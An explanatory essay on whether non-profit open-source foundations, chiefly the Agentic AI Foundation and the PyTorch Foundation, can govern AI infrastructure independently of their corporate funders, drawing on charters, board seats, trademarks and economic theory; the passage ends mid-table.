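# Can non-profit open-source foundations govern AI infrastructure independently of corporate interests?

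## What open-source foundations own, and which parts of AI they reach

On 9 December 2025 three companies gave software projects to a new non-profit, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Its rival OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for instructing coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Block, the payments company behind Square, contributed its own agent, goose. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced the same day that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft had joined at the top membership tier. By 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations, with Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation among the newest.

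The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, which grew up around the Linux operating system and now hosts many kinds of shared software. It also hosts PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks. Companies that build and sell AI provide most of the funding for these projects, which raises the question of whether the projects' non-profit owners could ever act against those companies. The answer depends largely on what the owners own, which is less than the word "foundation" suggests.

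Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept or reject changes to a project. Anyone who dislikes their decisions can copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call a fork. The database MariaDB, for example, began as a fork of MySQL. An open-source foundation is a non-profit body that holds the legal assets of open-source projects and sets rules for running them.

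Plenty of open-source software has no foundation. *Open Source Is Not One Thing* (Ouf and Hussein, 2026) sorts open-source software into fourteen overlapping kinds, a scheme it offers as a working hypothesis. In company-backed projects such as MongoDB, one firm owns and directs the software. In foundation-governed projects, a neutral non-profit holds the name and other intellectual property, and member dues and corporate sponsorship pay the costs. In "co-opetition", a category based on only a handful of studies, competing firms assign their own staff to shared work, as on the core of Linux. Kubernetes, the software that many cloud providers use to run programs across large numbers of servers, fits both of the last two kinds because it has a neutral owner and rival firms' employees write the code. Much of the shared AI software described below looks similar.

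### What there is to hold

In slides pitching its services to new projects, the Linux Foundation (2023) justified its existence by saying that companies do not generally trust one another to own things on a community's behalf. It listed logos, trademarks, web domains, code accounts and contributor agreements as "potential control points". It said it managed more than 700 trademark registrations and applications, 1,000 domains and 15,000 code repositories for about 980 projects.

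The trademark matters most because the licence lets anyone copy the code, while the trademark's owner decides who may sell a product under the project's name. Owners must police a trademark or lose their rights in it, so a company that kept the name of a shared project would have to keep telling its competitors what they could call their products. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) gives this as the main argument for neutral ownership.

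That article's example is Kubernetes. Google, which started the project, insisted that the Linux Foundation own the name. In March 2017 the companies involved met in Berlin to work out how they could use the name on commercial products, and a group of them then spent months defining what a compatible version had to do. A group within the project still controls that definition, which is enforceable because the foundation owns the name. This account comes from the party with the most reason to favor the arrangement, but the mechanism is clear.

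The other assets are duller and can matter a great deal on a bad day:

- **Domain.** Whoever controls the web address controls the official documentation and download links. LF Energy's *Project Websites*, the rules for a Linux Foundation branch that hosts energy software, require the parent foundation to own each project's domain name.
- **Repository.** The owner of the account where the code lives can add maintainers, remove them or lock everyone out.
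- **Release keys.** These are the passwords and cryptographic signatures with which a project publishes official versions. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 97 million times a month. Anyone able to publish under the official name could reach a large share of those users with the next update.

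Foundations often don't own the copyright in their projects' code. Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), contributors keep the copyright in what they write and offer it under the Apache licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed commercial products. Some foundations do take copyright, or collect broad permissions through contributor agreements, which can allow them to change the licence later. MCP's arrangement doesn't give its foundation these rights, and neither the foundation nor Anthropic can take back code already published.

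The licence gives everyone the right to use the code now. Whoever holds the name, the domain, the repository and the keys can decide what happens to the official version later. Foundations exist mainly to hold these control rights.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is everything people use to build and run AI systems, from chips to the services customers pay for. Foundations own something at most of these layers, ranging from a whole working product to little more than a specification.

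| Layer | What companies own | What foundations hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | RISC-V, an open specification of the instructions a processor obeys |
| Data centres | Buildings, servers, power contracts, network equipment | Kubernetes; a claim to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium name |
| Training software | Private tools and in-house versions | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Ray, Helion |
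| Serving software, which runs finished models | Private serving systems | vLLM |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nearly all leading models, including those anyone can download | Safetensors, a file format for storing weights |
| Registries, from which developers download software and models | Hugging Face's model store | The Python Package Index |
| Protocols and agent tools | Products built on the protocols | MCP, Agent2Agent, AGENTS.md, goose and others |
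| Hosted services | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Nothing |

Foundations are strongest in the middle of the table. The PyTorch Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, has six projects. They include PyTorch itself; DeepSpeed, which makes training very large models more efficient; Ray, which distributes work over clusters of machines; and Helion, which helps programmers write the low-level routines that run on AI chips. It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors* reported that Meta contributed Helion, and that Hugging Face, the company with the model store, contributed Safetensors.

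The PyTorch Foundation's summer 2026 update on these projects, *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, also shows where the foundation's ownership ends. vLLM could run Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 from the day they were released, but those models belong to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Helion's engineers tuned it for Nvidia's Blackwell processors and, in partnership with Google, for Google's AI chips. The foundation's software connects some companies' models to other companies' hardware, but the foundation owns neither. It also holds the Safetensors format, which gives it no control over the weights people store in that format.

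Gleanmark's trademark record *Joint Development Foundation Projects, LLC* shows that a Linux Foundation affiliate applied in August 2025 to register the name of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes specifications for the networks inside AI data centres. A name and a specification can shape what manufacturers build, but they don't give the affiliate ownership of the network hardware.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has grown quickly at the protocol layer. Its *Projects* page listed ten projects in late October 2026, including Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks, and Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to models. The page's source-code link for Agent Skills, a format for packaging expertise that agents can reuse, led to a repository under Anthropic's account. There may be a mundane explanation, such as an unfinished transfer. But a foundation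 can list a project before every control point has moved to the foundation, so an outsider has to check each one.

The foundations in the table mostly hold things that are easy to copy, such as vLLM's code, while companies hold scarce things, such as data centres. In their 2026 slides, speakers for the PyTorch Foundation suggested that "coordination layers are where the leverage is" and that the foundation should expand to cover them. This is partly right, because once every chip maker and cloud provider supports the same framework, even a giant company would find it hard to leave. But the leverage comes from adoption by those same companies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all work with MCP, for example. If their makers moved together to another protocol, the AAIF would still own the MCP name, but few people would use the protocol.

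### Legal forms, and who can enforce them

State corporation law and federal tax law each classify US open-source foundations. The state classification determines whom the directors answer to, and the federal one determines which purposes a tax-exempt foundation may pursue.

A charity takes its tax status from section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. It must exist for listed public purposes and cannot operate for the benefit of private interests, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*. Enforcing the directors' duties falls largely to state governments. Most state attorneys general can take action against directors who breach their duties and can dissolve the organisation, according to *Charities Regulation 101* from their national association, NAAG. In California, the Attorney General has primary responsibility for protecting the assets of public benefit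 corporations, the state's usual form for a charity (Public.Law, *Government Code section 12598*). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, is such a corporation. It has no members, so neither paying companies nor users can vote out its board. If the board failed in its duties, correcting it would fall mainly to the state.

Trade associations such as the Linux Foundation come under section 501(c)(6). The IRS's *Exemption requirements* for these "business leagues" state that an association must work to improve business conditions in one or more lines of business, rather than perform services for particular persons, and must have meaningful support from its members. These requirements support neutrality among competing companies, but the association's purpose is still to promote their industry. The guidance also allows for advancing "the interests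 of the community", though an association that set out to hold back its own industry would be an odd fit for the exemption.

The Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024) require directors to act in good faith and in what they reasonably believe to be the best interests of the corporation, rather than of the company that appointed them. The Linux Foundation is an Oregon mutual benefit corporation, and the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 65* allows any director to sue on such a corporation's behalf, as well as members with two percent of the votes or any 20 members, whichever is less. The Attorney General may sue in this way only for public benefit and religious corporations, which excludes the Linux Foundation. Those who can sue are therefore mostly the paying companies and the directors they choose. The list does not include developers whose livelihoods depend on PyTorch or, on the face of the bylaws,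 the Linux Foundation's non-voting associates, the class reserved for non-profits and governments.

The AAIF is a directed fund inside the Linux Foundation, in effect a budget with a charter and a board, so it has neither form in its own right. *The LF Edge Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2021) makes an older fund of the same type responsible for raising, budgeting and spending money for a family of projects, and leaves the governance of each project to a separate charter. The AAIF divides responsibility in the same way. Its board decides on money and admits new projects, while the maintainers of MCP keep control of the protocol's technical direction.

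MCP sits in a compartment of another company, LF Projects, LLC, which must approve any change to the project's governance rules. Trea's *LF Projects, LLC*, a trademark listing, shows the same company applying for the vLLM trademark in May 2025. The Overture Maps Foundation's *Privacy Notice* places that mapping project inside a company owned by a second body, and the Linux Foundation is that body's only member. Anyone trying to enforce a duty will usually trace it to the Linux Foundation's directors, whichever entity formally holds the project.

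A donation can transfer legal ownership of a project without changing who controls it day to day. Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that MCP's governance model would not change, and the MCP project told users in its own announcement that little would be different.

### What independence would mean

Everything so far concerns stewardship, which means looking after shared code or specifications, including the licence, the name, the releases and the rules for making decisions. Oversight is the power to inspect, restrict or stop an AI system or its developer. Foundations of this kind have almost no such power because of how they license their code. The Linux Foundation requires its projects to use an open-source licence for their code, and the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to forbid particular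 fields of use. To bar a company from building MCP into a reckless product, the AAIF would have to abandon open source. Mazin Gilbert, its executive director, says members are asking how to verify what agents do and who is accountable for it. The AAIF can write a standard on that, but it cannot make a developer adopt the standard or open its systems for inspection. The non-profit that controls OpenAI has a claim to that sort of power, but the power comes from corporate control of the developer and could not come from owning a trademark or code repository.

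Independence can also mean independence from a single company or from a whole industry, and people often confuse the two. Transferring the Kubernetes name from Google made the project more independent of Google, but no more independent of the cloud industry, whose companies wrote the compatibility rules and benefit from them. A foundation can treat Amazon, Google and Microsoft with complete fairness and still never do anything that all three would dislike.

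Three tests make the idea concrete enough to check against evidence.

On paper, the Linux Foundation can decide against its largest funders, since a majority of its directors may expel any member for any reason after notice and a hearing. But most of those directors work for member companies. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) guarantees a board seat with each of eight $350,000 top-tier memberships, according to its *Members* page.

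The Kubernetes trademark gives the foundation a way to enforce its decisions. A cloud company whose version fails the compatibility tests can keep running the code, but it has no right to market the result as conformant Kubernetes.

A company that resigns from the Linux Foundation gets no refund for the rest of the year and has no claim on the foundation's property. The foundation therefore keeps the names and domains, but it loses the company's engineers and next year's dues.

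## What economic theory predicts about foundations and their funders

When Google let the Linux Foundation own the Kubernetes name, it gave up the power to decide later which of its rivals could use the name. Economists can explain this as self-interest. A company that keeps such a power can scare off the partners it needs, so it may earn more by giving the power away. The same reasoning suggests that the power should go to someone other than the public.

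### Investing first and bargaining later

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define owning something as holding its control rights, meaning the right to decide anything about it that a contract hasn't given away. These rights matter because no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and later wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more.

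Two parties each invest in their relationship, and some of what they invest would be worth little anywhere else. They later find out which decisions need making, and then they bargain. Grossman and Hart assume the bargaining goes smoothly, so a worthwhile second print run happens whoever owns the press, but ownership affects how the parties divide the gain. Both parties foresee this when they invest. A party that expects to lose most of the gain will therefore invest too little, or nothing at all, which economists call the hold-up problem.

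To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a technology company controls a popular framework for training neural networks. A chipmaker could spend $10 million this year on code that makes the framework run well on its chips. The code would earn the chipmaker $15 million in extra profit next year, leaving it $5 million better off.

Next year, though, the technology company redesigns the framework and has to decide whether to keep supporting those chips. It asks for $12 million to do so, perhaps as a discount on hardware. The chipmaker can't get its $10 million back, and paying leaves it $3 million better off than refusing, so it pays. Overall it loses $7 million. A chipmaker that foresees this never spends the $10 million, so the technology company gets no payment and its framework runs on fewer chips.

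The owner could promise never to make a design choice that hurts one chipmaker, but that promise would be very hard to define, let alone enforce. The chipmaker needs to keep at least $10 million of the $15 million to break even, so even an equal split would deter it from investing.

| Who controls the framework | What the chipmaker keeps next year | Result after the $10 million | Does it invest? |
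|---|---|---|---|
| A company that takes $12 million | $3 million | Loses $7 million | No |
| A company that splits the gain equally | $7.5 million | Loses $2.5 million | No |
| A neutral foundation with dues of $1 million | $14 million | Gains $4 million | Yes |
| A foundation whose board has a one-in-three chance of dropping support | $9 million on average | Loses $1 million on average | No |

A neutral foundation changes the answer because it has no chip or cloud business that would profit from the threat. The transfer has to happen before the chipmaker decides whether to invest, since it is meant to make investing safe. If rival chipmakers can outvote this one, the foundation is not neutral in practice, and the chipmaker faces the same problem with a different owner (last row of the table). With these numbers, it will invest only if it puts the chance of losing support below about 27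 percent.

Giving up control can also discourage the company that built the framework from improving it. Suppose an improvement would cost the company $6 million and bring $4 million to the company and another $4 million to chipmakers. While the company controls the framework, it might bargain for $3 million of the chipmakers' gain, which would bring its return to $7 million and make the improvement worthwhile. Without control it would get only its own $4 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement. The transfer therefore produces the $5 million gain from the chipmaker's investment but loses the $2 million gain from this one. It would be a mistake if the loss were larger than the gain.

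Yue and Nagle (2025) argue in *Igniting Innovation* that moving control of open-source software generally shifts the incentive to invest from one company to others, rather than creating new incentives. They expect chipmakers to care more than most about who has control. Companies that use a framework to build applications need only its public interface, which the owner is unlikely to change much because all users share it. A chipmaker depends on code written for its own products, which the owner could drop without affecting anyone else. When Yue and Nagle studied PyTorch's 2022 move out of Meta, they found that chipmakers did respond more than users.

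### Who should hold control

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the argument to larger groups. Its example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only possible customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later strike a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. The three split the 240 equally, and the chef's 80 doesn't cover the cost of learning. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire any skipper and split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

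On a first reading, Hart and Moore's theory seems to count against giving foundations control. They conclude that outsiders should hold no control rights, because paying them off leaves less for the people who invested. A foundation looks much like their skipper, an extra party to the bargaining who has made no investment and could be replaced.

But that conclusion assumes the investors could allocate ownership at random. When two investors need the same asset and one of them owns it, the owner gets the full return on its investment and the other gets half. If an outsider joins them and any two of the three can decide, each investor gets two thirds. Hart and Moore reject this arrangement because random ownership would give each investor three quarters on average. Amazon and Google will not assign ownership of Kubernetes at random, so an outsider's vote is a reasonable way to stop either from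 dominating, at least where half the return would be too little to persuade the weaker one to invest. The outsider in the model also takes a share of the gains, and a foundation that takes a smaller share does less damage.

Hart and Moore's results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes foundations will represent the public. They find that if a project needs more than half of some key group to succeed, that group should decide by simple majority. This roughly describes a foundation board on which each large funder has a vote. If one investor matters far more than many small ones, and no particular small investor is essential to the others, they find that the large investor should have all the control. They also conclude that someone who invests nothing and can be replaced should have no control.

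Most people affected by AI are in that last position. Hart and Moore leave out harm to them because their measure of success counts only the gains and costs of people who trade with one another. A foundation could therefore solve the hold-up problem perfectly without protecting the public any better than before.

### What the ban on distributing profits can and can't do

Companies still need a reason to believe that the foundation itself won't exploit them. The usual reason, from *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981), is that a non-profit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint.

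Hansmann asked readers to imagine a business that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor will never meet the children, so the owners could deliver less milk and keep the difference. The managers of a non-profit have less reason to cheat because they can't keep the savings, beyond reasonable pay for their work. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases in which buyers can't check what they are getting.

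Anyone can check open-source code by reading it, but a foundation's member can't easily see how much its own dues added to the result, or how the foundation will use a trademark five years from now. Lee (2010), in *Organizing the Unorganized*, applied Hansmann's theory to open-source foundations and argued that two groups have reason to prefer a non-profit. Volunteers often don't want to work for free for somebody else's shareholders, and companies fear depending on a platform that a competitor owns. Lee's evidence came from interviews with thirteen officers of ten non-profits and two companies, and people who run non-profits can be expected to think well of them. One interview helps show when the non-profit form matters. A founder of Sleepycat, a database company, said that its few developers agreed fairly easily to organise as a business. That agreement is much harder to get among hundreds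 of contributors who want different things.

Legal scholars have since criticised the contract-failure theory. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts contract failure as an explanation for charities that serve donors, but not for non-profits that serve their own customers. Trade associations fit the second description better. Hwang and Lund (2025) also discuss the theory's limits. A summary of their argument, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), points out that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients are poor judges of dentistry. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. Non-profit status alone is therefore weak evidence that a foundation will behave well.

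The bigger problem is that the rule covers only the distribution of profits. For example, a foundation with $5 million to spend and three cloud companies on its board can't send them the money. But it can buy test servers for the features they sell, hire an engineer to fix the bugs their customers report, and put their requests at the top of the development plan. The companies save money they would otherwise have spent themselves, without receiving a dividend.

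A trade association that serves its members' commercial interests isn't abusing its non-profit status. In 1929 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to refuse that status to a group of Chevrolet dealers because its main aim was to increase its members' profits. Hansmann thought it absurd to bar trade associations on such grounds, since members who pay for a service are entitled to receive it. He objected only when an organisation secretly used profits from its other customers to subsidise the people in charge. By that standard, a foundation could spend its board members' own dues on their priorities, but it might be acting improperly if it overcharged independent developers for training and quietly spent the surplus on those priorities.

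The ban on distributing profits makes a foundation a safer owner for companies that distrust one another, because its staff can't keep the profits from betraying one of them. But the ban does little to prevent capture, in which the foundation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to be independent of.

### Who is on the other side of the table

Some foundations have been arrangements between companies and communities of programmers, rather than among companies alone. O'Mahony and Bechky (2008), in *Boundary Organizations*, studied four open-source projects whose members had set out to challenge the established software industry and ended up working with it. The two sides kept their different aims and set up "boundary organisations" between them to settle how a project made decisions, who could be a member, who owned the assets and who controlled the writing of the software. Companies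 could deal with a legal body, and the programmers didn't have to become their employees.

This is a form of independence from industry, but it works only if people outside the companies can refuse them. The projects in the study had their own communities before companies got involved, whereas all three of the AAIF's founding projects came from companies. If the leading maintainers are also company employees, the foundation is mainly a boundary between companies.

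Research on commons, resources that a group shares, gives a more hopeful picture of self-government. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for decades. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that simply letting people talk to one another led them to take less from a shared resource, contrary to the predictions of standard game theory. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also led her to doubt that governments always manage such resources better than their users.

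Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tended to share certain features. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them, beginning with clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it. What people take should be related to what they contribute. Most people affected by the rules should have a say in changing them, and those who monitor behavior should be at least partly accountable to the users.

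Copying code doesn't use it up, as fishing can use up a fishery, but maintainers' time and the money for test servers are limited. If we treat those as the commons and the companies that rely on them as the users, a foundation can do quite well on Ostrom's list. Members pay dues, sit on committees and watch one another closely. Deciding who is "affected" is harder. A few hundred farmers who share a canal can meet and vote on when to open the gates, but the people affected by AI software include almost everyone with a phone, and hardly any of them know that the AAIF exists. A foundation can serve its members well and still neglect these people, just as a well-run irrigation association can leave the next village downstream short of water.

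In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why giving everyone a formal say might not help much. Members of a large group often fail to act on a shared interest because each can leave the work to others. A small group does better because one member may gain enough to act even if nobody else helps. Hansmann noticed the same advantage in trade associations, whose members are established businesses that can easily contact one another.

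Suppose a change to a protocol would save each of the AAIF's eight top-tier members $2 million and cost each of ten million developers $5. The companies would gain $16 million in total, and the developers would lose $50 million. Each company could justify paying $350,000 for a board seat to argue for the change, but no developer would have good reason to spend a weekend reading committee minutes to save $5.

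People who attend meetings know their own employers' problems in detail and tend to believe that solving them is good for the project, so none of this requires a conspiracy or bad faith. Olson's argument also applies to the companies to some extent. Each wants the others to pay for maintenance, so a foundation may end up depending on the one or two members that gain the most from the software, and those members are then the hardest to overrule.

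### How much the threat of a fork is worth

Open-source developers have a good reply to much of this, which is that they can fork a project. If a foundation starts serving its funders at everyone else's expense, the others can copy the code and carry on without the foundation, which isn't possible with a bank or an electricity grid.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses open to people who are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may be the first to go.

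A fork copies the code and its licence, usually with the full change history. It starts without the official name, domain and release keys, so most users will keep downloading the official version until somebody persuades them to switch. The maintainers may stay with the original project and keep their salaries. An AI framework also needs constant testing on expensive chips, and forking the code doesn't provide access to them.

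The earlier example shows how valuable a fork must be to protect the chipmaker's investment. Suppose the chipmaker can respond to the owner's threat by running its own copy of the framework, and that this would be worth $2 million to it after costs. It would never accept less than $2 million, so the two sides are bargaining over the other $13 million. If they split that equally, the chipmaker ends up with $8.5 million, which is more than the $7.5 million it would get without the fork but less than the $10 million it has to spend. To recover that $10 million, it would need a fork worth at least $5 million, a third of the value of the official version. Against the tougher owner, who takes four fifths of the amount being negotiated, the fork would need to be worth almost $9 million.

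A large cloud company might be able to sustain a fork, because it has engineers and servers and can make its own version the default for its customers. A volunteer or a small firm usually can't. The licence gives everyone the same right to fork, but the threat of forking gives far more bargaining power to the companies that already fund the foundation. They can also leave more simply, by stopping their payments and reassigning their engineers.

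Forks are even weaker for protocols. Someone who dislikes a change to PyTorch can run an older copy alone and still train a model. But a private version of MCP can't connect to a tool that supports only the official one, so dissenters have to persuade others to switch with them.

The threat of a fork limits a foundation that has annoyed several companies or is dominated by one, because the unhappy companies have the means to leave together. MariaDB and other forks show that people sometimes carry out the threat. Users can also benefit when their interests match those of a company willing to pay for a fork. They have much less protection when every company with enough engineers to maintain one is happy with what the foundation is doing.

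### Predictions that evidence could refute

If the hold-up argument is right, moving a project from a company to a foundation should attract investment mainly from firms that must adapt their products to it. Ordinary users should change their behavior less, and the company that gave the project away should eventually contribute less. An equal increase from everyone would suggest another cause, such as publicity.

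Relicensing should be rarer in foundations than in single-vendor projects. In his work on the economic case for foundations, Riehle notes that the firm behind a single-vendor project expects to earn revenue directly from it. That firm has a motive to restrict competitors' use of the code, but in a foundation those competitors are often members. If foundations changed licences as often as single vendors do, neutral ownership would be worth much less than its supporters believe.

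Economic theory predicts that charters will protect in detail against any one company, for example by limiting how many seats it can hold, but will protect much less against all the companies acting together. A board on which users or public representatives could outvote the funders would be evidence against this prediction, provided they used their votes. The theory also predicts that forks will survive mostly where companies pay for them, and that a foundation will cope more easily with losing one large funder than with losing several at once, even if it keeps all its trademarks.

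The most important prediction is that foundations will sometimes rule against a large funder when other large funders want them to, but will rarely do serious harm to the interests of all their large funders to protect outsiders, including the public. A lack of public fights wouldn't settle whether this is true, because a board might quietly drop any proposal that its funders would hate. But it would be strong evidence against the prediction if, in a few cases, a foundation defied its main funders as a group, enforced its decision and kept operating after they withdrew their money.

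## What the charters say about who decides

The Agentic AI Foundation's rules closely fit the prediction that charters will guard against control by any one company but not by all of them together. Eight large companies each have one guaranteed seat on its governing board, so none of them can dominate it, but together they can outvote everyone else. The rules of its best-known project, MCP, give two engineers a veto over everything and give companies no seats.

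### Eight seats, all taken

The Agentic AI Foundation has three paid membership tiers and one free tier. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more than those that do.

| Tier | Yearly dues | Place in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat and eligibility for every standing committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate candidates for a board seat that the tier shares |
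| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | The right to nominate people to committees |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | Free | No vote and no board seat |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays $350,000 a year, for a total of $2.8 million. The tier is full, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat. This protects the foundation from a rich newcomer that wants to steer it, but it also stops newcomers from diluting the eight members' votes.

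The Platinum companies have most of the votes, but they probably don't pay most of the dues. Fourteen Gold members pay as much as the whole Platinum tier. In February, board chair Nalley (2026) listed 18 new Gold members in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase and Red Hat, and seven more had joined by late October. At list prices, those 25 members owe $5 million a year, and they share one or two board seats with the rest of their tier. The Platinum companies differ from Huawei mainly in having joined earlier, though three of them also contributed the founding projects.

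The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people in July 2026. Seven came from Platinum companies, including Nalley of Amazon and a treasurer from Google. The eighth, Zhong Wu of Shopify, represented the Gold members. Block had nobody on the list, although the engineer who created goose represented it on the technical committee. In September the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* announced a seat for Matt Vasey, the charity's senior adviser on AI strategy. If Block fills its seat and Wu keeps his, the board will have ten members.

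The AAIF's membership terms are subject to its charter and don't include a voting threshold. On the ten-member board, the Platinum companies have eight votes, enough to win without the other two directors under a simple majority (six votes), two-thirds (seven) or three-quarters (eight). Under a simple majority, six Platinum companies paying a total of $2.1 million could decide a question. Three votes could be enough if half the board can hold a meeting and only the directors who attend are counted.

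These voting rules limit the power of any single company. Anthropic gave the foundation its most valuable project, but it has one vote in ten on the foundation's budget. It can't pass anything alone or, under any of the thresholds above, block anything alone. As a group, the elected and philanthropic directors are in a much weaker position than the eight Platinum companies. They would need eight seats to tie a vote against those companies and nine to win one.

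The Platinum companies won't vote together on most things. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, Cloudflare runs networks, and Bloomberg mostly sells financial information. They could easily disagree over which projects to admit or how much to spend on conferences. Their combined votes matter on the rarer questions where they agree with each other but outsiders don't, such as whether to hold back a profitable kind of agent until somebody has shown that it is safe. The users of such an agent don't elect anyone to the board.

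The board may also be able to change how its seats are divided. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers a Linux Foundation fund for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, lets the fund's board amend the fund's charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. If the AAIF follows the same model, the companies with a majority could add or remove seats for Gold members or the public. The AAIF already reserves the right to change or discontinue membership benefits at any time.

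### What the other members have gained

The AAIF has opened many of its activities to lower membership tiers since its first months, but most of these activities involve giving advice rather than making decisions.

In February the board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum company. The Agentic AI Foundation still listed the same arrangement in July, with Anthropic's representative as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. The committee writes the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. According to the foundation, the committee also checks a project's "status and health" before the project can join.

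The committee's reviews can involve its members' commercial interests. Suppose a start-up offers the foundation a protocol that does the same work as MCP. Anthropic's representative would chair the committee reviewing it. Anthropic would have only one vote in eight, and its rivals on the committee might welcome an alternative to MCP, but every other reviewer would also come from a large company that had to decide whether to support the new protocol. Neither the start-up nor the maintainers of existing projects would be entitled to a vote.

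The AAIF could have set up its technical committee differently without leaving the Linux Foundation. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance's *TAC Charter* reserves up to seven seats on the alliance's technical committee for technical projects and another for someone chosen from academic or research nominees. These seats don't guarantee independence, since a project's representative may well work for a member company, but a project can at least send someone no funder appointed. The AAIF does let anyone watch its committee's fortnightly meetings, live or recorded.

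Working groups have opened up much more. The board created seven of them early in 2026, on subjects such as security, agents that buy things, and regulatory compliance. Nalley's February account describes their chairs inconsistently, once as all Platinum members and once as a mix of Platinum and Gold members. By May, no Platinum company held a chair. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page listed chairs from Cisco, IBM, Shopify, Runlayer and Diagrid, and one co-chair each from OpenAI and Google.

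In April, the Agentic AI Foundation's written benefits listed no right for Gold or Silver members to chair a group. In June, *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026) announced that members could chair groups, propose new ones and serve on committees, after many of them had found the route to contributing "foggy". Associates can now propose groups too, subject to approval. The foundation's *AAIF Turns One* reports that by its first anniversary it had eight working groups and five board committees, including one for start-ups and one for access to AI around the world.

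Working groups give members real influence, because the people who write the first draft of a security standard often determine most of what ends up in it. A Silver member with a good engineer may get more from a working group than a Platinum member gets from its board seat. But the groups send their proposals to the board and the technical committee, which both had Platinum majorities in February 2026 and still have them after the later changes.

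Public bodies have gained the least. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined in 2026 as an Associate, as did Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and neither has a vote. As a non-profit, the Gates Foundation could presumably also have joined for free, but the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists it as a Gold member. Vasey's seat may be a second elected Gold seat or one the board created for the purpose. Either way, the AAIF's first director from a philanthropy comes from one that gave out more than $8.4 billion in 2025. A digital rights group with six employees would struggle to get a seat the same way.

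### Two people with a veto over MCP

None of the voting above decides what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its rules, Maintainers look after particular parts, such as the software kits for one programming language, while Core Maintainers steer the specification as a whole. Core Maintainers appoint and remove Maintainers, and can overrule them by majority vote.

Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The rules use programmers' traditional title for this role, "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Under the rules, the Leads should explain their reasoning in public, but they have no term limit.

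All these positions belong to people rather than companies. If a Core Maintainer leaves Google for a start-up, they keep the position, and Google has no right to send a replacement. This helps prevent companies from treating seats as their property, but the rules don't limit how many maintainers may share an employer, so one company could employ all of the Core Maintainers.

Changing MCP's rules is harder than changing the protocol. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, in writing and with the exact new wording. After at least five days for comments, the Core Maintainers hold a recorded vote, and two-thirds of them must approve. LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, must then approve it.

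The Leads count as Core Maintainers, so there are eight voters. An amendment needs six votes, so any three voters can block one. The project lists their names without their employers, which makes it hard for users to see how close any company is to either number. Nalley identified Soria Parra and Paul Carleton as Anthropic staff in February, and Nick Cooper works for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had at least two votes, and a third employee among the eight would let it block any amendment.

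But votes are the less important part of the system, as a comparison of what different groups of colleagues could do makes clear:

| One company employs | What its staff could block | What its staff could pass |
|---|---|---|
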